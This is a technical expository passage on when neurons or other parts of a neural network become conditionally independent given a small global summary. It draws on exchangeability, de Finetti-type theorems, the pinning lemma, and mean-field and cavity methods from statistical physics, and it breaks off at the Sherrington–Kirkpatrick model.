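# When the parts of a neural network become independent given a shared global summary

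## What does it mean for parts of a network to be independent given a summary?

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small, similar units called neurons. A computer uses examples to adjust the connections between them until the outputs are useful. Large networks have so many units and connections that a complete description explains very little. Physicists met the same problem in gases and magnets. The force on one atom in a magnet depends on very many other atoms, but often only through a few collective quantities, such as the atoms' average direction. Given those quantities, knowing one atom's state barely helps predict another's. Physicists call such a quantity an order parameter. A more general name for a small set of them is a global summary.

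Much of the theory of very wide networks uses this idea. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) surveys theories that replace a network's individual settings with a few macroscopic quantities. In some of these theories, the neurons become more nearly independent as the network grows. Whether the trained networks people use have this structure is a separate question. The answer matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network produces its outputs, because researchers could hope to study parts one at a time if the parts were independent given a short summary. A part here can be a single neuron, a group of neurons, or an attention head, which is a component of language models that moves information between positions in a text.

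### Neurons, layers and training

Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, gives the standard definition of the simplest design, the fully connected network. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in a picture. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input number by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant called a bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, $z$. A fixed function $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activation into an activation. A popular choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer repeats the operation on the activations of the layer before:

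$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\,\sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

A layer's width, $N$, is its number of neurons, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Every neuron in layer $\ell+1$ receives the same $N$ activations and differs from the others in that layer only in its bias and row of weights.

Training begins from random weights. In Hanin's setting, each weight is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance proportional to $1/N$. This scaling keeps the sum above from growing as layers get wider. A variant of gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts every weight by a small amount to reduce the network's error on the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights usually finish with different weights.

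So the neurons are independent by construction before training. They may not stay independent during training, because each weight's update depends on an error that all the neurons produce together. If one neuron already accounts for some pattern in the data, training changes the others less to fit that pattern.

### Conditional independence and the covariance formula

Two parts with states $x_i$ and $x_j$ are conditionally independent given a summary $s$ if, for every value of $s$,

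$$P(x_i, x_j \mid s) = P(x_i \mid s)\,P(x_j \mid s).$$

If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are independent given $s$, someone who already knows $s$ cannot predict $x_i$ better by learning $x_j$. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, give the example of fever and headaches, which are correlated although nobody thinks that one causes the other. We look for a disease that causes both, and it is a satisfactory explanation only if the correlation disappears among people who have the disease and among people who don't.

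A standard identity, the law of total covariance, splits any covariance into a piece that the summary accounts for and a piece that it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid s],\,\mathbb{E}[x_j \mid s]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average covariance that remains at a fixed value of $s$, and conditional independence makes it zero. The second term is the covariance that arises because both parts depend on $s$.

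Suppose each part obeys $x_i = 0.6\,s + \varepsilon_i$, where $s$ has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ have mean zero and variance 0.64 and are independent of $s$ and of each other. Each part then has variance $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and any two parts have correlation $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. If $s$ and the noise terms are normally distributed, an observer who sees only that $x_j = 2$ should predict $x_i = 0.72$. An observer who knows that $s = 1$ should predict $x_i = 0.6$, whatever the value of $x_j$. The second term of the formula accounts for the whole correlation of 0.36.

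The numbers are an example of a construction at the end of Suppes and Zanotti's paper. Any two normally distributed variables with a positive correlation $\rho$ below 1 are uncorrelated given a third variable that has correlation $\sqrt{\rho}$ with each of them. Here $\rho$ is 0.36 and its square root is 0.6.

In a network, the observer doesn't know $s$ and usually substitutes an average over the parts, which works well when there are many parts. The average of 1,000 parts in the example equals $0.6\,s$ plus noise of variance 0.00064, so it determines $s$ almost exactly. But conditioning on the exact average makes the parts slightly dependent, because if one part is above the average, the rest must on balance be below it. This gives each pair a correlation of $-1/(N-1)$, or about $-0.001$ for 1,000 parts. It is one reason most claims of conditional independence in this field are approximate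 and become more accurate as width increases.

Covariance is also only a partial test of independence. If the conditional covariance is $+0.3$ at half the values of $s$ and $-0.3$ at the other half, it averages to zero even though the parts are dependent at every value. And two quantities can have zero covariance while the size of one predicts the size of the other, as happens in a random network.

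### Independent over what?

In a trained network, the weights are fixed, and every activation is fixed for a given input. Calling two neurons independent therefore has no meaning until we specify the source of randomness.

One source is the random start, along with any other randomness in training. Call this seed randomness. The question is then about a whole population of networks: across many training runs, with the input held fixed, does the state of neuron 1 help to predict the state of neuron 2? (A Bayesian version draws networks from a posterior distribution, which weights each setting of the weights by how well it fits the data and a prior.) Hanin's untrained networks supply a clean example. For a fixed set of inputs and fixed weights up to layer $\ell$, the neurons of layer $\ell+1$ are exactly independent, because each has its own freshly drawn row of weights. They all share one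 table of covariances, with an entry for each pair of inputs $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$:

$$\Sigma_{\alpha\alpha'} = C_b + \frac{C_W}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma\big(z_{j;\alpha}^{(\ell)}\big)\,\sigma\big(z_{j;\alpha'}^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The constants $C_b$ and $C_W$ set the spread of the initial biases and weights. Each entry measures how similarly the previous layer responds to the two inputs, averaged over its neurons. Hanin calls such averages collective observables, and the table is more commonly called a kernel. The kernel is all that the next layer's neurons have in common. For ten inputs, it holds 55 distinct numbers, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

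Two neurons in a layer are dependent when we don't condition on the kernel. Their covariance is still zero, because the weights are as likely to be negative as positive, but the covariance of their squares is not. For a single input, applying the covariance formula to $z_i^2$ and $z_j^2$ leaves only the second term, which is the variance of $\Sigma$ across random networks. This variance is of order $1/N$ from the second layer on. Hanin proves that, for a class of activation functions that includes the hyperbolic tangent, these correlations grow in proportion to depth divided by width, so the neurons in a wide but very deep network may be far from independent even before training.

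With input randomness, the weights of a single trained network are fixed and only the inputs vary. In a network that classifies photographs, many neurons may have large activations on bright photographs and small ones on dark photographs. Overall brightness would then be a candidate summary, and the test is whether one neuron's activation still helps predict another's among photographs of equal brightness. This sense of independence is the closest to ordinary interpretability work, which usually concerns one particular network.

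Neither sense implies the other. Suppose two neurons receive the same single number $x$ as input, so that $z_1 = w_1 x$ and $z_2 = w_2 x$, with $w_1$ and $w_2$ drawn independently. At any fixed $x$, the neurons are independent across seeds. But in a single network with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -0.5$, $z_2$ is always $-0.5z_1$, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated across inputs.

The reverse case needs two unrelated inputs, $a$ and $b$. Suppose training always produces one neuron that copies $a$ and another that copies $b$, and the random initialisation determines which is which. The two neurons are then independent across inputs within any one network, but dependent across seeds when the input is fixed. If $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, for example, an observer who finds 3 at neuron 1 knows that neuron 2 holds $-1$. Specialised neurons like these, each doing something no other neuron does, remain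 a problem for theories that treat neurons as interchangeable samples.

The third sense concerns interventions. Parts are independent in this sense if changing one, for instance by setting its activation to zero, doesn't change the others. The two neurons above with weights 1 and $-0.5$ pass this test despite their perfect correlation, because they are in the same layer and neither feeds the other. Parts can also be statistically independent when one causally affects the other. Let $x_1$ and $b$ be independent fair coin flips with values $\pm 1$, and let a later neuron compute $x_2 = x_1 b$. Then knowing $x_1$ doesn't help predict $x_2$, but flipping $x_1$ always flips $x_2$.

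An intervention can also come before or during training. A researcher might delete a neuron and retrain the rest without it, which tests how the neurons affected one another during training. The cavity method, a calculation from physics, uses this kind of removal. Zeroing an activation in a trained network cannot reveal this influence because it leaves the weights unchanged.

### Why the summary must be small

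The claim that some summary makes the parts independent is trivial without further conditions. Suppes and Zanotti proved that a set of two-valued variables has such a summary exactly when the variables have a joint probability distribution. Their question came from quantum mechanics, where a joint distribution may not exist. The activations of a network always have one, so they always meet this condition.

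Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996), in *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, extend the result to continuous variables and sketch the short proof. Three variables with values $\pm 1$ have eight possible joint outcomes. If the summary takes a different value for each outcome, every variable is constant given the summary, and constants are independent of everything. Suppes, de Barros and Oas call the construction "purely mathematical", and Suppes and Zanotti had already written that its "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest. For twenty on-or-off neurons, the summary would need up to 1,048,576 values, one for each joint state that occurs, so it would not compress the network's state.

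Under input randomness, the complete input fixes every activation in a deterministic network, so the neurons are trivially independent given the input. Under seed randomness, the complete list of weights does the same. We learn nothing from either case about how the network is organised.

The main requirement is therefore a short summary, but it is almost as important to choose the summary before running the test. A researcher who fits a summary to 1,000 recorded inputs and allows it 1,000 different values can give each input its own value, which leaves one observation per value and no way to measure a correlation. A flexible enough search for a summary will cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. It helps to test the summary on fresh data or to use a theory to specify it in advance.

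The claim is also easier to refute if the theory restricts how the parts may depend on the summary. Suppes and colleagues report a theorem about two exchangeable two-valued variables, meaning that swapping their labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If both must have the same expected value at each value of the summary, then a summary that removes their correlation exists only when that correlation is zero or positive. This is because the first term of the covariance formula is then zero, and the second is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid s]$, which can't be negative. Under this restriction, a negative correlation is enough to refute the claim.

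Parts can be independent in every pair without being independent as a whole collection. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent fair coin flips with values $\pm 1$ and $x_3 = x_1 x_2$, every pair among the three is independent, but any two of them determine the third. A search for correlated pairs would find nothing. Small pairwise correlations can also add up. Suppose the 1,000 parts in the earlier example still have a correlation of 0.01 with one another after $s$ is known. Few experiments would detect that in any single pair, but it makes the variance of the average about eleven times what independence would give. Since a network's output is typically a sum over many neurons, an error of this size could matter a good deal.

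Finally, the independence should survive interventions. Suppes and Zanotti call removing correlations a significant milestone, but not the end of the search for causes. A quantity that is only correlated with the real common influence may make the parts independent on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If the parts interact only through the summary, changing one part while holding the summary fixed should leave the others unchanged.

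### Background and foreground

Parts that interact with each other add a complication, because they produce the summary themselves, whereas a disease is an outside cause. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026), in *Mean field sequence*, explain this by distinguishing a large, stable background from a small foreground. The Earth's motion depends heavily on the Sun, while the Earth's pull on the Sun is slight enough to ignore. The same division works when the foreground is a piece of the background. For example, a drop's motion in a cup of water depends on the currents, but removing the drop barely changes them.

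Two assumptions turn this picture into a calculation. The background statistically determines how each small component behaves, and the components together make up the background. Each assumption gives an equation, and both equations must hold at once, a requirement called self-consistency. Suppose each part of a toy system takes the value $1 + 0.5\,m$, plus noise that averages zero, where $m$ is the average of all the parts. If $m$ were 3, the parts would average 2.5, not 3. The only consistent value is $m = 2$, because the parts then average 2. Vaintrob and Greenspan compare this with the price at which supply meets demand.

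They regard the assumption about individual components as the weaker of the two, and they state it rigorously in a footnote: small foreground systems are conditionally independent, to leading order, given the background. The number of bakeries in one district will fluctuate even in a steady economy, but the assumption is that those fluctuations don't depend on the fluctuations next door. It fails when local interactions dominate, as in markets for rare goods that are hard to transport, or in the two-dimensional Ising model, a model of a magnet in which each atom interacts only with its nearest neighbours on a grid. Sometimes a finer background makes the assumption hold, though each refinement makes the summary longer. A single temperature and magnetic field for the entire Sun is too crude, but a separate background for each chunk a few metres across works well, since such a chunk is still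 enormous compared with an atom.

In a neural network, the foreground is a single neuron, described by the function that gives its activation on every input. Vaintrob and Greenspan's background is a table with an entry for each pair of inputs. Each entry is found by multiplying each neuron's activations on the two inputs and summing the products over neurons. Hanin's kernel is the same kind of table. They expect this picture to suit neural networks because so many are densely connected, which means each neuron receives a sum over a whole layer and no single term contributes much. They tested it on a small trained network by training 2,048 new neurons separately against the network's background.

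*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows how much the assumption simplifies the mathematics. The original problem involves $N \times d$ interacting weights, for $N$ neurons with $d$ weights each. The model treats every neuron as an independent sample from one shared distribution, and its summary is a set of coefficients that measure how strongly the average neuron aligns with each of several basis functions. This reduces the problem to a single list of $d$ weights. A computer solves it by guessing the coefficients, working out the distribution of neurons they imply, recomputing the coefficients from that distribution, and repeating until they stop changing.

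A later layer can still combine neurons that were sampled independently. If half the neurons in the shared distribution respond to $a$ and half to $b$, a large enough sample will contain plenty of both, even though no neuron's role depends on its neighbour's. But this independence is across seeds. Within any one network, the activations of a neuron that responds to $a$ and one that responds to $b$ will still be correlated whenever $a$ and $b$ are correlated in the data.

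## How much of this independence comes for free?

General theorems guarantee some conditional independence no matter what a network has learned, even if it has learned nothing. We therefore can't learn anything about training from an experiment that shows only this guaranteed amount.

### Relabelling the neurons

If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher, 2018) uses this symmetry to prove a result about trained weights.

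Before training, the neurons' weights all come from the same distributions, so the neurons are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Each step of gradient descent preserves this symmetry, because swapping two neurons before the step gives the same weights as swapping them after it. The neurons therefore remain exchangeable throughout training. The same argument works for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent. *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to several designs used for images, and shows that the neurons' activations on any fixed input are exchangeable too.

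All of this concerns the distribution over random seeds. In a single trained network, neuron 1 may respond to fur and neuron 2 to sky, so swapping them would change their joint distribution over photographs.

The proof uses almost nothing about learning. Tsuchida and colleagues point out that it would still hold if each training step made the error worse. Exchangeable neurons also need not be independent. In the earlier example, the two neurons that copy $a$ and $b$ in a random order are exchangeable, but each one's state determines the other's.

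### De Finetti's theorem and its finite version

Exchangeability does lead to conditional independence when there are infinitely many parts. De Finetti's theorem shows that any infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences whose members are independent and identically distributed. An equivalent form writes each part as

$$x_i = f(A, B_i),$$

where all the parts share $A$, each part has its own $B_i$, and these ingredients are independent of one another. Given $A$, the parts are independent, so $A$ is a global summary. Formally it is a single random number between 0 and 1, which sounds very small, but its infinitely many digits can encode an entire probability distribution.

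The exact theorem can fail for a real layer because the layer is finite. The two copying neurons are a counterexample. With $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, their covariance is $-4$, and a mixture of the required kind can't produce a negative covariance.

Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1980 that an approximate version survives. Take any $k$ of $N$ exchangeable parts. Some mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences matches their joint distribution to within

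$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2N}$$

in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

In the proof, we write each neuron's state on a ball and put all $N$ balls in an urn. The key step, according to *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement* (2024), is that once we know the urn's contents, exchangeability makes every ordering equally likely. The first $k$ neurons are therefore $k$ draws without replacement. If we put each ball back before the next draw, the draws would be exactly independent. The two procedures differ only when the second one picks the same ball twice. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair has a $1/N$ chance of a repeat, which gives the bound. Averaging over the possible contents of the urn gives the mixture.

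For 10 neurons from a layer of 4,096, the bound is $90/8192$, or about 0.011. An experiment on ten neurons at a time is unlikely to detect a departure that small. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger groups, and at 92 neurons the bound passes 1, the largest possible distance. It weakens more slowly for on-or-off neurons, because their bound grows in proportion to $k$ rather than $k^2$. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) gives this bound as $4k/N$, or about 0.1 for 100 neurons.

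In the worst case for the general bound, every training run produces the same 4,096 distinct neurons in a random order. Every neuron is specialised, yet the joint distribution of any ten is within 0.011 of a mixture of independent draws. For 92 neurons, the distance to the nearest such mixture is about 0.64. So near-independence in small groups across seeds is not evidence against specialisation.

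### The size of the urn

The summary in this proof is the complete contents of the urn, which is the empirical distribution of the neurons. For on-or-off neurons and a single input, this is just the number of neurons that are on. But a theory of the whole layer has to describe each neuron by its weights. If each of the 4,096 neurons has 4,096 incoming weights at 16 bits each, the layer takes about 268 million bits to describe. The urn leaves out only the order of the neurons, which saves $\log_2(4096!)$, or about 43,000 bits, less than 0.02% of the total.

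Weights between two hidden layers raise a further problem because the neurons in both layers can be relabelled. In the corresponding theorem for infinite tables, which Tsuchida and colleagues take from the probabilist David Aldous, the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ is $f(A, B_j, C_i, D_{ji})$. Two receiving neurons then share $A$ and every $C_i$. There is one $C_i$ for each neuron in the layer below, so symmetry alone allows a shared summary that grows with the width of the network.

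### Conditioning on a few of the parts

According to the pinning lemma, the average pair of variables becomes nearly independent if we "pin" a few variables chosen at random, which means revealing their values and conditioning on them. The lemma holds for any joint distribution of variables with finitely many values. It requires no symmetry, so it also covers the neurons of one trained network across inputs.

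*Estimating Random Variables from Random Sparse Observations* (Montanari, 2007) proved an early version of this result for hidden variables observed through noise, as in error-correcting codes. Such variables can be strongly correlated at certain critical noise levels, and revealing a small random fraction of them removes these strong correlations. *Approximating CSPs with Global Cardinality Constraints Using SDP Hierarchies* (Raghavendra and Tan, 2011) gave a short proof in a different setting, dividing a graph into two equal halves.

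Their proof keeps track of entropy, which measures uncertainty. The unit here is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A variable with $q$ possible values has entropy of at most $\ln q$. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the amount by which learning $Y$ lowers the entropy of $X$ on average, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the average entropy of a randomly chosen variable after $t$ random pins. One more pin lowers it by the average mutual information of a random pair:

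$$\Phi(t) - \Phi(t+1) = \mathbb{E}\big[I(X_i; X_j \mid t \text{ pins})\big]$$

Entropy starts no higher than $\ln q$ and can't fall below zero, so the first $k$ drops total at most $\ln q$, and at least one of them is no larger than $\ln(q)/k$. Informally, if the variables stayed strongly dependent, each pin would keep removing a lot of uncertainty about the rest, and soon there would be none left to remove.

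For on-or-off variables and $k = 70$, the bound is $0.693/70$, or 0.0099 nats, with at most 69 pins. The published constants differ. Raghavendra and Tan use $k-1$ in the denominator, which gives 0.01005, while *Subexponential LPs Approximate Max-Cut* (2019) restates the lemma with $k$. Montanari reveals each variable with a small probability instead of fixing the number of pins, and the resulting inequality gives about 0.02 nats for fair coins when the expected number of pins ranges up to 70.

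A hundredth of a nat still allows substantial correlation. For variables with values $\pm 1$, the covariance can be as large as $\sqrt{2I}$, or 0.14 here. If 1,000 parts all had correlations of 0.14 with one another, the variance of their average would be about 140 times what it would be under independence. Guaranteeing an average covariance as low as 0.01 takes nearly 13,900 pins, more than three times the number of neurons in our layer.

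A cleverer proof wouldn't reduce the number of pins needed by much. In *Mean-field approximation, convex hierarchies, and the optimality of correlation rounding*, Jain, Koehler and Risteski (2018) studied a model magnet in which every pair of atoms interacts with a random strength. They showed that after $t$ pins, the magnet's average covariance can remain above a constant divided by $\sqrt{t}$, whichever atoms we pin. This refuted a conjecture that far fewer pins would be enough.

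Variables with more possible values also need more pins. An activation recorded at 16 bits has 65,536 possible values, so reaching the same 0.01 nats can take about 1,100 pins, over a quarter of the layer.

Average mutual information can also be small when some neurons are strongly dependent. Suppose the 4,096 neurons form 2,048 pairs, and both neurons in a pair always take the value of the same fair coin flip, with a separate coin for each pair. Averaged over every possible pairing of two neurons, the mutual information is only 0.00017 nats before any pinning, yet each neuron can be predicted perfectly from its partner.

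### Dependence among all the parts at once

Two older quantities measure the dependence of a whole collection. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, develops the theory of both. The total correlation, due to Watanabe, is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy:

$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

The dual total correlation, due to Han, starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the uncertainty that each part keeps when all the others are known:

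$$\mathrm{DTC} = H(X_1,\dots,X_n) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(X_i \mid \text{all the others})$$

Each is zero exactly when all the parts are independent together. They can otherwise be very different, as three layers of 4,096 on-or-off neurons show:

| Layer | TC (nats) | DTC (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron copies one fair coin | 2,838 | 0.69 |
| 2,048 pairs of identical twins | 1,420 | 1,420 |
| 4,095 independent coins, and a last neuron equal to their product | 0.69 | 2,838 |

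Total correlation, computed at a fixed value of the summary, directly tests joint conditional independence. In the earlier example, 1,000 parts keep a pairwise correlation of 0.01 after $s$ is known. If they are normally distributed, each pair shares only 0.00005 nats of mutual information, but the total correlation of the whole set is 3.8 nats.

Pinning can control larger groups too. *Rounding Large Independent Sets on Expanders* (2024) uses a version for groups of any fixed size. Repeating the entropy argument for random groups of ten bounds their average total correlation by $45\ln(q)/k$, which is $\ln(q)/k$ for each of the 45 pairs in a group. For on-or-off neurons, getting this bound down to 0.01 nats takes about 3,100 pins out of 4,096.

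Austin proves that dual total correlation (DTC) is a lower bound on the information a summary must carry about the parts to make them exactly independent. A mixture of $m$ product distributions (distributions in which all the parts are independent) therefore has a DTC of at most $\ln m$ nats. In the table, the copied coin needs a summary of one bit, and the twins need 2,048 bits, one for each pair.

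The main theorem is a converse. If DTC is at most $\delta^3 n$, the joint distribution is a mixture in which most components are close to product distributions and the component label carries at most DTC nats of information. "Close" means that we could turn a typical component into a product distribution by changing, on average, less than a fraction $2\delta$ of the parts. A variant of the theorem also bounds the number of components, but the bound grows exponentially with DTC.

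The proof again uses pinning, applied to a carefully chosen set of variables. Austin notes that earlier arguments of this type controlled only small groups, usually pairs, whereas this one controls all the parts at once. The result requires DTC to be small, which no general theorem guarantees for a trained network. The bounds are also loose at realistic widths. With $n = 4{,}096$ and $\delta = 0.1$, DTC can be at most 4.1 nats, and the conclusion still allows changes to about 800 neurons.

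A large DTC also doesn't rule out a good approximate summary. The layer in the last row of the table has a DTC of 2,838 nats, yet replacing one neuron with a fresh coin flip would make all its neurons independent.

### Which summary, and is it the same in every run?

None of these theorems gives a useful summary. In de Finetti's theorem, the summary is the whole population of neurons. In the pinning lemma, it is the states of some randomly chosen neurons, and a different random choice would usually work as well. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) set a more useful standard in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*. They require a summary to have far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons, and to obey a closed set of equations that predict the network's performance as it learns.

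In theories of very wide networks, kernels are part of such a summary. A kernel leaves out much of what the urn contains. Rotating a layer's activations in the space with one axis per neuron can change every neuron's responses without changing the kernel. So the claim that neurons are independent given only the kernels is much stronger than what exchangeability implies.

Symmetry doesn't determine the kernel, either. Tsuchida and colleagues trained a network with 3,072 neurons in each layer to reconstruct small photographs. The neurons were exchangeable under both ordinary gradient descent and Adam. With gradient descent, the kernels generally stayed close to their form at random initialisation, but with Adam, reducing one small constant in the update rule changed them sharply.

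The summary may also vary from one training run to the next. Suppose half of all runs produce a layer with an average activation of 1, and the other half produce a layer with an average of 3. A single neuron followed across many runs then averages 2, which is not the average of any actual layer. Tsuchida and colleagues call this the ergodic problem, after a similar difficulty in statistical mechanics. Exchangeability doesn't solve it, so they had to assume that the average across a layer matches the average of one neuron across runs, and their experiments were consistent with that assumption. When the two averages differ, the summary has to include which kind of run took place. Neurons that are dependent across all runs may still be independent within each kind.

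## How does the cavity method show that parts decouple?

General theorems guarantee that a summary exists, but it can be as large as the layer it describes. In some models from physics, we can calculate the summary and count the numbers in it. The simplest is the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, where all the parts are exactly independent given a single number. Most models have no such number. For some of these, physicists use the cavity method, in which they remove one part, study the rest and then put the part back.

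### One number for the whole system

The Curie–Weiss model has $N$ units, each with a value $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and every unit attracts every other equally. If $S$ is the sum of the units, the probability of a joint state is

$$P(\sigma) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta S^2}{2N}\right).$$

States in which most units agree have a large $S^2$, so they are more probable. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the units tend to agree, relative to random noise. At $\beta = 0$ the units are independent coin flips.

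The square ties the units together, because it contains a product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ for every pair. An identity called the Hubbard–Stratonovich transformation replaces the square with an integral over an extra number $y$:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta S^2}{2N}\right) = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2\pi\beta}}\int \exp\!\left(-\frac{N y^2}{2\beta} + yS\right)dy$$

We can check this by completing the square in the exponent on the right, which gives $-\frac{N}{2\beta}\left(y - \frac{\beta S}{N}\right)^2 + \frac{\beta S^2}{2N}$. The exponential of the first term integrates to a constant, which the square root cancels.

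Now $S$ appears only to the first power, and $e^{yS}$ is a product with one factor $e^{y\sigma_i}$ for each unit. If we treat $y$ as another random variable, the units are exactly independent given $y$, each with conditional mean $\tanh y$, for any $N$ and any positive $\beta$. *The infinite extendibility problem for exchangeable real-valued random vectors* (2019) uses this model as an example of a finite collection for which de Finetti's conclusion holds exactly.

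Given the units, $y$ is normally distributed with mean $\beta S/N$ and variance $\beta/N$. So $y/\beta$ is the average of the units plus noise of variance $1/(\beta N)$. This amount of noise removes the slight negative correlation that conditioning on the exact average would create.

Summing over all states of the units gives the distribution of $y$:

$$p(y) \propto \exp\!\left(-N\left[\frac{y^2}{2\beta} - \ln\cosh y\right]\right)$$

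Because $N$ multiplies the bracket, $y$ is almost always close to a minimum of the bracket when $N$ is large. At a minimum, $y/\beta = \tanh y$. Writing $m$ for $y/\beta$ gives

$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

This is a self-consistency condition. When the average is $m$, each unit is pulled with strength $\beta m$ and so has a mean of $\tanh(\beta m)$, which must equal $m$. For $\beta$ up to 1, the only solution is $m = 0$. At $\beta = 1.5$ there are also solutions at about $\pm 0.86$, and the system is almost always near one of these rather than near zero, which is now a maximum of the bracket.

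Take $\beta = 0.5$ and $N = 1{,}000$. Near zero the bracket is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)y^2$, so $y$ has variance of about

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-\beta)N} = 0.001.$$

The covariance of two units is the variance of their shared conditional mean, $\tanh y$. For small $y$, $\tanh y$ is close to $y$, so the covariance is also about 0.001. This is too small to notice in a single pair, but over all pairs it doubles the variance of $S$, from 1,000 to about 2,000. At $\beta = 1.5$, the covariance of a pair is about 0.74 however large the system is, but the units are still exactly independent given $y$.

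At $\beta = 0.5$, $y$ is also a very small summary. Half of its variance is the added noise, so it holds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ nats (0.35 nats, or half a bit) of information about all 1,000 units together.

The trick requires the units to attract each other. If they repel each other, $\beta$ is negative, and the identity would need an imaginary $y$. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) shows that the same ratio $\beta/(1-\beta)$ governs the correlations in that case, so the covariance of a pair is negative. As we saw earlier, a summary that gives exchangeable units a common mean can't produce a negative covariance.

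### The rank of the couplings

Other models allow a different coupling $J_{ij}$ between each pair of units:

$$P(\sigma) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\right)$$

Suppose the coupling matrix is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank $R$. We can then write the exponent as a sum of $R$ squares, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r (x_r\cdot\sigma)^2$, where each $x_r$ is a fixed list of $N$ numbers. Applying the identity to each square gives $R$ numbers, $y_1,\dots,y_R$. Given these, the units are exactly independent, and unit $i$ has mean $\tanh(\sum_r y_r x_{ri})$. The summary therefore needs at most $R$ numbers, and $R$ is one for the Curie–Weiss model.

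Koehler, Lee and Risteski (2022), in *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models*, point out that only the large eigenvalues need this treatment. They introduce one number for each eigenvalue above a threshold just below 1. The units still interact through the remaining eigenvalues, but weakly enough that an algorithm that updates one unit at a time can sample their states efficiently. So a short summary can leave only weak interactions even when the matrix has high rank.

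The Hopfield network, a model of memory, is a good example of the exact version. It stores $M$ patterns, each a list of $N$ values $\xi_i^\mu = \pm 1$, in the couplings

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{M}\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu.$$

The rank is at most $M$. Löwe (2026) proves in *High-Temperature Increasing Propagation of Chaos and its breakdown for the Hopfield Model* that the units are exactly independent given $M$ numbers, whatever the patterns are. Unlike Curie–Weiss units, they don't all have the same conditional mean, because each unit's mean depends on its own entries in the patterns.

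Löwe also asks how many units are nearly independent without any conditioning. For random patterns and $\beta$ below 1, a group of $k$ units is nearly independent if $kM/N$ is small. If the number of patterns grows with $N$, but more slowly than $\sqrt{N}$, near independence fails for a fixed fraction of all the units. At $\beta = 1$, with a fixed number of patterns, it fails even for groups of size proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. So the summary matters most for large groups.

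When a network of 1,000 units stores ten patterns, the summary needs only ten numbers. But Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013), in *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*, report that such a network of $N$ units can store up to about $0.138N$ random patterns, so near that limit the summary for 1,000 units has about 138 numbers. The size of the summary then grows in proportion to the network, and its numbers have complicated joint behaviour. Ali, Boursier and colleagues (2026), in *Free energy of the Hopfield model*, start from the same transformation and arrive at a second disordered system, with two interacting groups of variables, which they then have to solve.

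When the matrix has full rank, the method gives no compression. We can always remove negative eigenvalues by adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which doesn't change the probabilities because $\sigma_i^2 = 1$. But this usually raises the rank. For 1,000 units that repel each other equally, the resulting summary has 999 numbers. *Estimating Ising Models in Total Variation Distance* (2025) writes the general summary as the complete list of units plus random noise, which is hardly better than the trivial summaries we began with.

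### Removing one unit

The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model is the standard case of full rank. We draw each coupling independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$, set $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, and then keep the couplings fixed. With a constant push $b$ on every unit, the distribution is

$$P(\sigma) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j + b\sum_i\sigma_i\right).$$

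Angle brackets, as in $\langle\sigma_i\rangle$, mean an average over the units' fluctuations with the couplings held fixed. Advani and colleagues explain that when physicists apply this mathematics to learning, the network's weights fluctuate and the training examples supply the fixed disorder. The mathematics then describes the Bayesian version of seed randomness.

The couplings have random signs, so the average of the units doesn't determine the pull on any one of them. A more useful order parameter measures how strongly the units lean, whichever way each one leans:

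$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle\sigma_i\rangle^2$$

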